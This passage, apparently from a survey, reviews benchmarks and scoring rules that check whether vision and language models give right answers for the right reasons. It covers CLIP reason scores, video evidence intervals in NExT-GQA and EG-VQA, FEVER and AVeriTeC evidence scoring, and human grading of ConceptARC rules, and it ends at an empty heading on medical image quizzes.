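Suppose a picture of a cat has three reference reasons: large round eyes, a furry body and a triangular face. A model that answers "cat" and finds the eyes and the body gets 0.67 RR and 0.33 RW. If it answers "dog" with the same two reasons, it gets 0.67 WR and 0.33 WW. RW here can mean either that the model gave a false reason or that it missed a true one.

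The formula has no penalty for extra false reasons, so a model that named ten features, including all three correct ones, would get full credit. This couldn't happen in the experiments because each method returned exactly as many reasons as the image had reference reasons, so each false reason took the place of a true one. Marking free writing with the formula would require a limit on the number of reasons or a separate score for precision.

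Rasekh and colleagues also proposed a way to use CLIP that needs no training. It picks features one at a time, then chooses the category whose vector best fits the image and those features together. The table compares this method with the why prompt, which had already been trained on the single-reason versions of these sets.

| Test set and method | RR | RW | WR | WW | Answer accuracy | Reference reasons found when the answer was right |
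|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, why prompt | 36.94 | 60.62 | 0.67 | 1.78 | 97.6 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10, new method | 41.18 | 57.29 | 0.00 | 1.53 | 98.5 | 42 |
| ImageNet, why prompt | 2.92 | 56.95 | 1.88 | 38.26 | 59.9 | 5 |
| ImageNet, new method | 8.35 | 20.82 | 3.92 | 66.91 | 29.2 | 29 |

The new method gives fewer right answers than the why prompt on five of the six test sets, and on ImageNet it halves answer accuracy. The paper still presents it as an advance in both accuracy and reasons, and treats RR as the only score to maximise. When the method's answers are right, its reasons are much better, but whether that justifies the lower accuracy depends on the use. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the why prompt, because it can return the same feature twice and the new method never does.

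Further training on the multi-reason images raised the new method's RR on CIFAR-10 to 58.92%. When the model answered correctly, it found about 60% of the reference reasons, which is again close to what reciting would achieve. These images have about 3.5 reference reasons each, so a model that picked that many at random from a list of six or seven features would find 50% to 60% of them.

The two papers by Rasekh and colleagues also disagree with Mao and colleagues about how to connect a reason with a category. *ECOR* argues that a model should first find the reason and then use it to predict the category, and reports a 144% improvement in joint accuracy over the why prompt on ImageNet+. By the rules of probability, the two orders must give the same joint probability for image x, category c and reason r:

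P(c | x) × P(r | c, x) = P(r | x) × P(c | r, x)

The 2025 paper tests this by dividing the left side by the right, which should give 1. With "because" sentences, the ratio was 5.7 on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on SUN at the setting that made the probabilities most even. With the new method, it was about 1.0. Rasekh and colleagues conclude that CLIP doesn't understand "because" as a condition.

A simpler explanation may be that the ratios reflect the calculation more than how well CLIP interprets the word. The dataset sizes in *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference* give an average of 5.6 features per category for CIFAR-10 and 4.3 for SUN, almost the same as the ratios. The other two datasets match just as closely. We would expect this if the probabilities were nearly even and the researchers had used one probability, calculated over all the sentences,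 for both P(r | c, x) and P(c | r, x).

### Where the feature is in the image

A model can name a true feature without finding it in the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Ma and Peng (2024) therefore ask for "double-correct predictions", in which the answer is right and each reason rests on the right part of the image. In one of their examples, CLIP correctly reports a red traffic light, but its evidence comes from red balloons.

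Their other example is less convincing. GPT-4V wrongly says that a truck's door is closed, and explains that the door lines up with the cab and shows no gaps. Li and colleagues call this a wrong prediction with a correct rationale. But if the door is open, the description is probably false too, even though it supports the answer, so a stricter marker would label the example WW.

The reference reasons came from GPT-4, which listed over 4,000 features for the 1,000 ImageNet categories, arranged in trees. The tree for a robin, for example, includes its breast, beak and tail, and each part has properties such as colour or length. Four people rated the features for a sample of 150 categories, and the average scores for factual accuracy, completeness and visual distinctness were all above 4.5 out of 5.

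For the location test, the researchers calculate how much each patch of the image contributes to the match with a phrase such as "pointed beak", which gives a heat map. They keep only the points more than one standard deviation above the average. Then they compare the remaining heat map with a hand-drawn outline of the part, dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. A heat map that covers half the beak and an equal area outside it would score 33%.

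On photographs of birds, CLIP's heat maps averaged 14.4%, with 28.0% for the torso and 3.1% for the beak. Li and colleagues trained CLIP to give different features different heat maps while keeping the combined evidence close to the category name. This raised the average to 21.9%, the beak score to 10.1%, and accuracy at naming the species from 51.5% to 56.0%. When they trained CLIP only to give different features different heat maps, the average fell to 8.6% and species accuracy to 25.8%, both below the original CLIP's results.

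Beaks and eyes score low partly because of the method. A diffuse heat map can leave a large area above the threshold, and a small part fills little of that area. Li and colleagues also report answer accuracy and feature location separately, without a joint score. A heat map for "beak" shows where the model finds a beak, not whether it used the beak to name the bird.

### Multimodal models in 2026

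*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) extended the location test to 26 multimodal language models, which take in images and write text. The researchers marked the evidence for 3,011 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and actions, on 1,000 images. They gave each model the same images and captions and measured its attention, or how heavily it weighted each part of an image while processing the word for a concept.

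The best model's point of strongest attention fell inside the marked area 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random maps. The best score was 46.6% for objects but only 23.9% for textures, materials and shapes. Three people checked a sample of 500 automatic annotation decisions, and 82.6% of their ratings were favourable, so annotation errors account for some of the misses.

Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model relies on. Three methods that train models to locate things in images raised the main *VIGOR* score by only 0.2 points each. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that getting better at locating things doesn't improve a model's internal evidence. It could equally mean that attention maps miss some of what the models learned. Using fixed captions makes the models easier to compare, but it leaves the main test with no answers to mark, so the test can't give a joint score.

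*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on naming organisms and, in separate questions, on visible traits such as the colour of a bird's wing. The trait questions are multiple-choice and leave out any other trait that is also true of the pictured bird, which avoids the problem of several valid reasons. Naming accuracy fell from 72% for the phylum, a very broad group, to 12% for the scientific name.

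Both 2026 studies cover only models with downloadable weights and at most about 38 billion parameters, so they don't measure the strongest commercial systems. Rayeed and colleagues test models on both names and traits using the same collection of bird photographs. Counting the photographs on which a model gets both right would give a joint score.

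## Pointing to the evidence in a video or a document

A model can support an answer by pointing to the evidence for it, such as a few seconds of a video or a sentence in an encyclopedia. Annotators record where the evidence is, and evaluators score the model's stated reason by measuring how much the location it gave overlaps with the annotated one. This takes less work than judging written explanations, but the scores depend heavily on how much overlap is required.

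### NExT-GQA and intersection over prediction

*Can I Trust Your Answer?* (Xiao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced NExT-GQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos that last about 40 seconds. One question is why a baby picked up one present from a group and moved to the sofa, and the correct answer is "Unwrap it". Three models answered this correctly but got another question wrong, which was why there was torn wrapping paper near the sofa at the end. Because the unwrapping explains both, the researchers doubted that the models had used it to answer the first question.

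In NExT-GQA, a model must give both an answer and the interval of video that supports it. Thirty annotators spent about two months marking 10,531 reference intervals for 8,911 questions, with at least two people on each question. The intervals last about seven seconds on average, or a fifth of the video. Xiao and colleagues left out questions such as "where is this?", because the answer is often visible throughout the video. They also left the training questions without intervals, so that models would have to learn to find evidence while being trained only on answers.

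Two measures compare the marked interval with the reference:

- intersection over prediction (IoP) = length of the overlap / length of the marked interval
- intersection over union (IoU) = length of the overlap / total length that the two intervals cover

The main score, Acc@GQA, is a form of joint accuracy that counts an item only if the answer is correct and the IoP is at least 0.5. If a question has several reference intervals, the score uses the one with the largest overlap.

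Suppose the reference interval runs from 10 to 20 seconds in a 40-second video:

| Marked interval | Overlap | IoP | IoU | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 s | 10 s | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 12–13 s | 1 s | 1.0 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 5–25 s | 10 s | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 15–25 s | 5 s | 0.5 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 0–40 s | 10 s | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |

Xiao and colleagues chose IoP because any moment that is enough to answer the question should count as evidence. If one second is enough to show the baby tearing the paper, a model shouldn't lose credit for leaving out the other nine. But IoP favours short guesses. *DiffGround* (Lee, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a single timestamp gets a perfect IoP if it falls inside the reference.

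### How far a lucky guess can go

A model that always marks the whole video has an average IoP of 21.1% on NExT-GQA, because the reference covers that share of the video on average. A guess of a single random instant would therefore fall inside the reference, and pass, about 21% of the time.

FrozenBiLM, the best of the 2024 models at answering, got 69.1% of the answers right. Its joint accuracy was 15.8%, compared with about 14.6% if it had picked a random instant each time.

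FrozenBiLM didn't output an interval, so Xiao and colleagues took the moment that received the most attention inside the model and extended it to nearby moments with high attention. They chose the cut-off for high attention that maximised joint accuracy. The intervals had an average IoP of 22.7% but an average IoU of only 7.1%, so most were probably very short. Marking the whole video would have given an IoU of 21.1%.

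FrozenBiLM's intervals passed the IoP test on 22.1% of all questions. Multiplying this by its answer accuracy gives 15.3%, the joint accuracy expected if right answers and right intervals were unrelated. The actual joint accuracy was 15.8%, so the model was barely more likely to give a right interval when its answer was right. The paper's introduction states that only 16% of the model's correct answers were grounded, meaning tied to the right part of the video, but the 15.8% is a share of all questions. As a share of correct answers it is 23%, which makes the wrong-reason share 77%.

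People did far better. On a tenth of the test questions, they answered 93.3% correctly and had a joint accuracy of 82.1%, for a wrong-reason share of 12%.

### Results on NExT-GQA since 2024

| System | Answer accuracy | Joint accuracy | Wrong-reason share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM, intervals from attention | 69.1 | 15.8 | 77 |
| TimeCraft, built on FrozenBiLM | 74.7 | 18.5 | 75 |
| GroundFormer | 61.7 | 21.5 | 65 |
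| EG-Reasoner | 78.7 | 23.3 | 70 |
| DiffGround, using GPT-4o | 78.7 | 35.0 | 56 |
| People | 93.3 | 82.1 | 12 |

The TimeCraft and GroundFormer figures come from *What You Ask is What You Ground* by Seo, Han and colleagues (2026), who developed GroundFormer. GroundFormer gives fewer right answers than TimeCraft, but more right answers with a correct interval. The comparison covers only systems trained without interval labels, and the best joint accuracy among them is 21.5%.

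That comparison leaves out *TOGA* (Gupta, Roy and colleagues, 2025), which reported a higher score, 24.6%, the year before, also without human interval labels. Its system cuts clips out of the training videos, describes them, and uses the cutting points as rough labels. Its language model alone has 7 billion parameters, compared with 211 million for the whole of GroundFormer.

The 24.6% and the 21.5% are only roughly comparable, because the two systems also answer in different ways. GroundFormer chooses among the options, while TOGA writes an answer without seeing them and GPT-3.5 then picks the most similar option. Writing an answer is harder than choosing one, but GPT-3.5 might match a vague answer to the correct option.

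Other systems had help locating events. Gupta and colleagues list Grounded-VideoLLM at 26.7% and note that it learned from interval labels in other datasets. *Multi-Agent Self-Improving Reinforcement Learning for Video Reasoning* (2026) reports 25.4% for a model with 2 billion parameters and a component trained to locate events. *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reports 32.1% for a model with 7 billion parameters.

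The highest of these scores, DiffGround's 35.0%, comes from a system with no training of its own. GPT-4o first guesses which action would answer the question. A second model uses that guess to pick eight frames, and GPT-4o then answers and lists the numbers of the frames that support its answer. The system then expands each listed frame to include all the continuous action around it. According to the paper, GPT-4o answers without seeing the options, but the published prompt includes them, so its answer accuracy is an ordinary multiple-choice score.

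Widening the intervals lowered joint accuracy from 38.5% to 35.0%, although it raised their average IoU with the reference from 19.9% to 25.5%. When Lee and colleagues replaced the score's IoP test with a requirement that IoU be at least 0.3, widening raised the result from 24.5% to 32.0%. A developer who used only the official score would have dropped a step that made the intervals more accurate.

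GPT-4o accounts for much of DiffGround's lead. With eight evenly spaced frames and none of the other steps, it had a joint accuracy of 30.5%. When the smaller Qwen2.5-VL replaced it, the full system's joint accuracy fell to 23.7%, partly because Qwen often gave the same frame numbers whatever the video showed. In another team's set-up, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had similar answer accuracy but a joint accuracy of only 11.1%. How researchers ask for the interval can therefore matter as much as which model they test. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

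Comparing scores across tests is even harder because the chance level differs between them. GroundFormer's joint accuracy is 30.7% on STAR, another set of video questions, which is nine points higher than on NExT-GQA. But STAR's reference intervals cover about 40% of the video, so a randomly chosen moment falls inside one about twice as often as on NExT-GQA. Half of GroundFormer's correct answers on STAR had a correct interval, ten points above chance. On NExT-GQA, 35% did, 14 points above chance.

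### The same interval for every question

Seo and colleagues found that the scores were low partly because two older methods marked almost the same interval whatever the question was. Intervals marked for different questions about the same video had an average IoU of 85.7% in one method and 88.9% in the other, compared with 21.3% for the reference intervals. In both methods, the component that locates the evidence receives the question as a single vector among 32 vectors for video frames and adds them all together, so the question has little influence.

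GroundFormer combines the question with the video earlier, and the IoU between its intervals is 28.2%, much closer to the reference value. But its intervals still don't overlap for the same pairs of questions as the reference intervals do. The correlation between the two patterns is only 0.121, compared with almost zero for the older methods. GroundFormer gives different intervals to different questions, but it passes the IoP test on only about a third of the questions.

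### Citing descriptions of the video

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ASSEMBLE*, used a different rule for models that read a catalogue of written descriptions instead of watching the video. Each description has a start and end time, and the models cite the ones that support their answer. An item counts if the answer is correct and at least half of the cited descriptions overlap, for any length of time, with a reference interval.

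On Video-Holmes, a test in which models have to connect clues from different parts of a video, Gemini-2.5-Pro answered 51.4% of questions correctly but had a joint accuracy of 6.75%. The paper's own model, which has 9 billion parameters and was trained to cite evidence, answered 54.1% correctly and had a joint accuracy of 16.5%.

These scores depend greatly on the rule. Wu and colleagues also calculated the stricter Acc@GQA, which was 0.11% for Gemini and 0.16% for their own system on Video-Holmes. On VRBench, which has longer videos, Gemini scored 9.7% and their system scored 16.8%, compared with 29.7% and 35.2% under the looser rule.

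The looser rule also favours long entries, which are more likely to touch a reference interval. Some catalogue entries describe a single moment and others summarise a longer part of the story. When the researchers removed the summaries for one version of their model on Video-Holmes, answer accuracy fell from 52.0% to 46.8%, and joint accuracy fell proportionally more, from 7.2% to 2.2%. They attribute this to the need to connect distant clues, and the drop in answer accuracy supports that explanation. But joint accuracy may have fallen further partly because the summaries were the entries that overlapped most easily with the reference intervals.

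### EG-VQA's graded score

An interval doesn't show what the model thinks happened in it, so *EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a written description with each one. It has 11,838 questions about 2,067 videos, mostly of everyday activities, cooking and other how-to tasks. Models write their answers instead of choosing from a list. Each question has an average of 2.27 pieces of reference evidence.

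Scoring the evidence takes four steps:

1. For each pair of a predicted and a reference piece of evidence, calculate the IoU of the intervals and the cosine similarity of the descriptions, which a language model has turned into vectors.
2. Multiply the IoU by the similarity.
3. Match each predicted piece with at most one reference piece, so that the total of these products is as large as possible.
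4. Divide the total by the number of predicted pieces to get precision, and by the number of reference pieces to get recall. The evidence score, s, is their harmonic mean.

The answer gets a mark, a, of 1 if it is fully correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. For N questions, the Grounded Answer Score is then:

GAS = (100 / N) × Σ aᵢsᵢ

Suppose the reference evidence is one event at 30–40 seconds and another at 50–70 seconds. A model gives only one piece of evidence, at 50–66 seconds, and its description has a similarity of 0.75 to the second event. The IoU is 16/20, or 0.8, and multiplying it by the similarity gives 0.6. Precision is 0.6/1 and recall is 0.6/2, so s is 0.4. The model earns 40 points on the item if its answer is fully correct, 20 if it is partly correct and none if it is wrong.

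Huang and colleagues also use a stricter evidence score, EG-F1, which counts a pair as a match only if the IoU and the similarity both reach set thresholds. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, the example has one match, a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its EG-F1 is 0.67. Once a match passes, its quality doesn't affect EG-F1, whereas every imperfection lowers GAS.

The table shows some of the results. Answer accuracy here includes half credit for partly correct answers. Dividing GAS by answer accuracy gives the average evidence score for the answers that earned credit.

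| | Answer accuracy | GAS | Average evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.95 | 33.81 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.95 | 6.81 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 45.24 | 2.29 | 5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.63 | 2.58 | 6 |
| EG-Reasoner, the authors' model | 42.71 | 7.14 | 17 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna answered almost equally well, but Luna's evidence scored about three times as high.

GAS isn't the percentage of items that are right on both counts. Even people, whose evidence was mostly good, got only about half of the available evidence points. One reason is that people who mark the right event often describe it in different words from the reference, and the formula treats this as a partial error. The effect of wording also shows up in the stricter EG-F1, where people scored 84.6% with thresholds of 0.3 for IoU and 0.5 for similarity, but only 47.7% when the similarity threshold alone was raised to 0.75.

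This may have helped EG-Reasoner, which trained on other questions from EG-VQA with a reward based on the same formula. It could have learned the style of the reference descriptions as well as how to find evidence. But style doesn't fully explain its results, because it located events better than Luna even when the researchers ignored the descriptions, and its 23.3% joint accuracy on NExT-GQA is about twice that of the model it started from.

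Written answers are harder to guess without the video than multiple-choice ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer accuracy on EG-VQA fell from 28.0% to 4.4% when it received only the question. On NExT-GQA, a version of FrozenBiLM trained without video still answered 56.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

### FEVER and complete sets of evidence

Fact-checking tests apply the same idea to text. FEVER, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues released in 2018, has 185,445 claims that people wrote by rephrasing or altering sentences from Wikipedia. A system has to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and for the first two labels it also has to cite Wikipedia sentences as evidence.

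Some claims take more than one sentence of evidence to settle, so the annotators recorded evidence in sets, each sufficient on its own. A system gets credit under the FEVER score if its label is correct and its first five evidence sentences include at least one complete set. For claims without enough evidence to settle them, the system needs only the correct label.

One claim in FEVER is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The reference set has two sentences. Sentence A, from the article on the riots, places them in Los Angeles County. Sentence B, from the article on the county, says that it is the most populous in the country. The score treats possible responses as follows:

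| Label | Sentences cited | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A and B | Yes |
| Supported | A, B and three irrelevant ones | Yes |
| Supported | A only | No |
| Refuted | A and B | No |
| Supported | A and an unlisted sentence that gives the same fact as B | No |

The best system in the 2018 paper labelled 50.91% of claims correctly but scored 31.87% when it also had to provide the evidence. More than a third of its correct labels came without a complete set of evidence. The winner of a competition later that year had a FEVER score of 64.21%.

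Irrelevant sentences are not penalised up to the limit of five, so a system does best by always citing five. HotpotQA penalises extra sentences, because each one lowers the precision in its joint F1. Its stricter score, joint exact match, gives credit only if the answer and the whole set of cited sentences match the reference. In the original 2018 paper, Yang, Qi and colleagues reported that their baseline system matched 45.6% of the answers, 20.3% of the sentence sets and 10.8% of both. People matched 83.6%, 61.5% and 52.3% respectively. Since people are unlikely to have misunderstood nearly two fifths of the passages, many of their mismatches on the sentence sets were probably disagreements about which sentences to include.

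### AVeriTeC and evidence from the web

Listing all the acceptable sentences is possible when the evidence comes only from Wikipedia, but not when it comes from the whole web, where hundreds of pages may report the same fact. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos faced this problem with AVeriTeC (2023), a set of 4,568 real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. They recorded the evidence as questions and answers, and compared its content instead of its source.

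The original AVeriTeC score used METEOR, which measures how many words two texts share, with some allowance for synonyms and word endings. The score paired the system's questions and answers with the reference ones to maximize their overlap. The verdict on a claim counted only if the evidence scored at least 0.25.

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two pieces of evidence mean the same thing. Suppose the reference evidence is "How many libraries did the council close in 2019? Four." A system might return evidence that the number of branches fell from eleven to seven that year, which is the same fact in almost entirely different words. Another might return "How many libraries did the council close in 2019? None," which contradicts the reference but shares nearly all its words.

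For the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, the organisers switched to a measure called Ev2R. A language model splits the reference evidence into single facts and checks how many of them the system's evidence supports. Ev2R should accept the first library example and reject the second, although the score also depends on the language model's judgement.

The winning score was 63% in 2024 and 33.17% in 2025. In 2025 the organisers changed the measure and also required entrants to use models with downloadable weights, run them on a single graphics processor and finish each claim within a minute. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that fact-checking systems got worse, and the two scores don't show how much of the difference came from stricter marking and how much from weaker models.

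### Valid evidence that the reference leaves out

In the last row of the FEVER table, the system cites good evidence and gets no credit because the annotators hadn't listed it. Thorne and colleagues measured how often annotators missed evidence by asking more experienced ones to check 1% of the claims without a time limit. The ordinary annotators had found only 72.36% of the evidence that the experienced ones found, although 95.42% of what they listed was correct. The missing 28% probably affects scores less than it might seem to, because a system needs to cite only one complete set of evidence, and that may be a set the annotators listed.

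Videos have the same problem. About 90% of the questions in NExT-GQA have one reference interval, but a girl may laugh at a dog several times, or an object that explains her laughter may stay in view after the interval ends. An experiment by Xiao and colleagues suggests that frames outside the interval often contain useful information. FrozenBiLM answered 69.1% of questions correctly with frames from the whole video, 68.5% with frames from inside the reference interval and 68.2% with frames from outside it.

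The researchers conclude that the models rely on language patterns and irrelevant parts of the scene. But the version trained without video scored only 56.7%, so the frames from outside the interval apparently added more than 11 points. Some of that gain may have come from general context, such as seeing that the video shows a birthday party, and some from real evidence that the annotators didn't mark, but the experiment can't separate the two.

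When people answered a NExT-GQA question correctly, the interval they marked passed 88% of the time. If many questions had good evidence outside the reference, people would presumably have marked it more often. Evidence missing from the reference may therefore explain a few of the models' failures on this test, but not wrong-reason shares of 56% or more.

Test-makers can reduce the problem by collecting the locations that systems propose and asking people to check those outside the reference. This takes more work than measuring overlap, and they would have to repeat the checks as new systems find new evidence.

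### The right place and the wrong inference

Overlap can also credit a model for evidence it didn't use to reach its answer. A model could correctly answer "Unwrap it" because people usually unwrap presents, and mark the right few seconds because the baby moves most then. In the FEVER example, a system could pick the two sentences because they share words with the claim, and choose "supported" because it learned in training where the riots took place.

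The descriptions in EG-VQA show whether the model has recognised the event, but not whether the event led it to the answer. Wu and colleagues likewise say that their own score measures overlap in time, not whether the cited content supports the answer.

They also tested whether the cited entries affected their model's answers by deleting those entries from the catalogue and rerunning the model. For comparison, they deleted the same number of entries at random. Answer accuracy was lower after deleting the cited entries, by 2.2 points on Video-Holmes, 2.6 on VRBench and 5.6 on CG-Bench, a third set of long videos. The cited entries therefore had some effect on the answers, but the model could usually reach the same answer without them. Other entries may have contained the same information, or the model may not have needed the evidence it cited.

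## What human readers find behind right answers

A program can grade a reason that a model picks from a list or points to in a video, but a person usually has to grade an explanation in the model's own words. Researchers have had people do this for coloured-grid puzzles and medical image quizzes. Depending on the model and the grading rules, the readers found fault with the reasons behind a fifth to just over a third of the right answers.

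### Written rules for grid puzzles

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new test grid. The set has 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 concepts.

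The researchers asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the finished grid and the rule in words. In the text version of the puzzles, each grid is a table of numbers from 0 to 9 that stand for colours. For comparison, the researchers used the grids and rules of people who had solved the same puzzles as images in an earlier study. A grid counted as correct only if every cell matched the solution.

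One member of the team classified each rule, a second reviewed the decision, and the whole team discussed doubtful cases. They used three classes, which one puzzle illustrates well. The solver has to delete the highest and lowest objects in the grid:

- **Correct-intended:** the rule uses the idea that the puzzle's designers had in mind. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only."
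- **Correct-unintended:** the rule fits all the demonstrations but uses some other pattern. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, and then by the number that stands for their colour, before the instruction "Remove the two shapes that come first in this sorted list".
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't fit all the demonstrations. o3 wrote, "Remove all smallest objects".

Gemini's rule produced the wrong grid here, but unintended rules can also give right answers. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to return the second smallest of the numbers that occur least often, which happened to be the one in the middle of the row.

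The table shows the results when the models could reason at medium effort and run Python code. The four columns after the first give percentages of the correct grids. The last column gives the percentage of all 480 puzzles for which the model stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Valid but unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable | Intended rules on all puzzles |
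|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 | 57.3 |
| Gemini, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 | 46.0 |
| Claude, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 | 57.5 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini, images | 5.8 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0 | 23.5 |
| Claude, images | 6.9 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 | 3.0 | 14.4 |
| People, images | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 | not known |

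With text, o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was also about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude, and about 7% for people.

The human figure is less certain than the others because 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear for the team to classify. Leaving these cases out raises the human share to about 9%. If people had used a bad rule in every one of them, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since a person can understand a puzzle and still describe it badly. The earlier study also collected no rules for people's incorrect grids, so nobody can say how often people saw the intended rule and then made a slip.

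With text, Claude's grid accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than o3's, but Claude stated the intended rule just as often. Some of the gap came from formatting, since Claude's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 59.2% when Beger and colleagues accepted grids in other formats, such as rows with extra brackets, while o3's did not change.

### Whether a valid but unintended rule is a wrong reason

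The gap between models and people depends mostly on whether valid but unintended rules count as wrong reasons. If only incorrect rules count, the models' reasons are nearly as good as people's. The wrong-reason share drops to 6% for o3, 8% for Gemini and 9% for Claude, compared with 5% of the human rules that the team could classify.

There is a reasonable case for accepting these rules. A few demonstrations can never rule out every alternative, and a solver who finds a rule that fits them all has completed the task as set. The model's input also includes the number codes, so a rule about their order describes the input accurately. Beger and colleagues say they don't consider such rules incorrect, only different from the ones people would be expected to use.

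The two classes can also be hard to tell apart. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to delete a magenta cell if it touches a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The team classified this as unintended because it uses connections between cells instead of containment. But being connected to the edge is close to a definition of "outside". The rule would fail only in special cases, such as a thick magenta shape whose inner cells touch no black ones.

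The case against accepting unintended rules that give right answers is that many depend on coincidences. In one puzzle about above and below, the solver has to use position to tell which of two colours is out of place. o3 instead picked the colour with the larger number and spread it upward over the other, which worked because the out-of-place colour happened to have the larger number in both demonstrations. Swapping the two colours would break this rule without changing the puzzle. In another puzzle, Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack as the colour that fills the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule fits the demonstrations and even the puzzle's other test grids, but it has nothing to do with which shape is underneath.

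The published percentages allow a more direct check. The team judged validity on the demonstrations alone, so the test grid shows whether a rule also works on a new case. Converting the percentages into counts gives the following results for text:

| | Intended rules | With a correct grid | Valid but unintended rules | With a correct grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 275 | 264 (96%) | 137 | 76 (55%) |
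| Gemini | 221 | 210 (95%) | 105 | 57 (54%) |
| Claude | 276 | 212 (77%) | 70 | 25 (36%) |

Unintended rules failed on the next grid about half the time or more. Mistakes in applying the rule can't explain most of these failures for o3, because its grid matched its own rule in 98% of the cases the team checked. Harder puzzles may produce both more unintended rules and more wrong answers, which would explain part of the difference between intended and unintended rules. Even so, a user who wants to apply a model's rule to new cases has good reason to prefer an intended one.

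Results on other puzzles also suggest that models rely on the number codes. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in ARC-AGI-1, the older and harder set of puzzles on which ConceptARC is based. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The change breaks rules about larger and smaller numbers but should not affect rules about spatial relations. However, the symbols may also be harder for the model to read as a grid, and the researchers did not examine the model's rules in this test.

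Testing a rule on more grids is another way to find out whether it generalises. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, partly to separate models that have found the rule from models that exploit accidental features such as colours. They tested only models with downloadable weights, and the best solved 63.5% of the grids on average. But every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

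Either unreliable rules or small slips would produce this pattern. A model that always finds the right rule but copies one grid in ten incorrectly would get all ten grids right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Mondorf and colleagues marked only the grids, so their results can't distinguish the two causes. Asking the model for its rule as well would help distinguish them.

### Right rules behind wrong grids

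In contrast, answer accuracy understated the models' abilities when the puzzles came as images. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often understood the rule but got the grid size wrong, misplaced an object by one cell or mixed up colours. The team found such visual errors in 49% of o3's responses and 77% of Gemini's.

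Joint accuracy would understate, even more than answer accuracy does, how often o3 found the intended rule in images. About 20% of its responses to images had both a correct grid and the intended rule, while twice as many had the intended rule, whether or not the grid was correct. Someone who wants to know whether a model has grasped an idea also needs the WR count, the number of responses with a wrong answer but the right reason.

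The image results also suggest that the number codes aren't the only source of unintended rules. When o3 was given grids as images, about 30% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, slightly more than with text. This is weak evidence, because o3 could use Python to turn an image into numbers, and a model that misreads a grid may write a rule that looks like a shortcut.

Beger and colleagues also counted words in the rules. People used more words for objects, such as "shape" and "line", while models used more words for parts of a grid, such as "cell", "row" and "value". They call this analysis preliminary because they chose the words by hand after reading the rules. It also compares people who saw pictures with models that received tables of numbers, so we should expect their descriptions to differ.

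### Repeating the puzzles

To see how much the results depended on chance, the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, using text and no Python. The overall proportions of the three classes were stable, but a model's rule fell into the same class in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the grids.

Inconsistent marking may explain some of this variation. However, two people who classified the same rule agreed 85% of the time, while any two runs agreed on the class 66% to 71% of the time, so the models were probably writing different kinds of rules in different runs. The wrong-reason share of 27% therefore describes how often o3 relies on other patterns overall, not a fixed set of puzzles that it misunderstands.

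A 2026 workshop paper, *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, used the same set of puzzles but had a second language model read the reasoning and judge whether the first model had understood the concept, regardless of its final grid. In 38% of 480 evaluations (three attempts at each of 160 puzzles), the judgment of understanding did not match the correctness of the answer. These mismatches included both right answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with sound reasoning.

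The comparable figure from the human marking is lower. In the study by Beger and colleagues, 19% to 24% of the responses to text puzzles were RW or WR if unintended rules count as wrong. The workshop paper's judge had more text in which to find fault because it read the reasoning instead of a one-line rule. The difference could also come from the model that solved the puzzles or from mistakes by the judge. In the workshop paper, 34% of results were also inconsistent across repeated attempts.

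### GPT-4V and medical image quizzes

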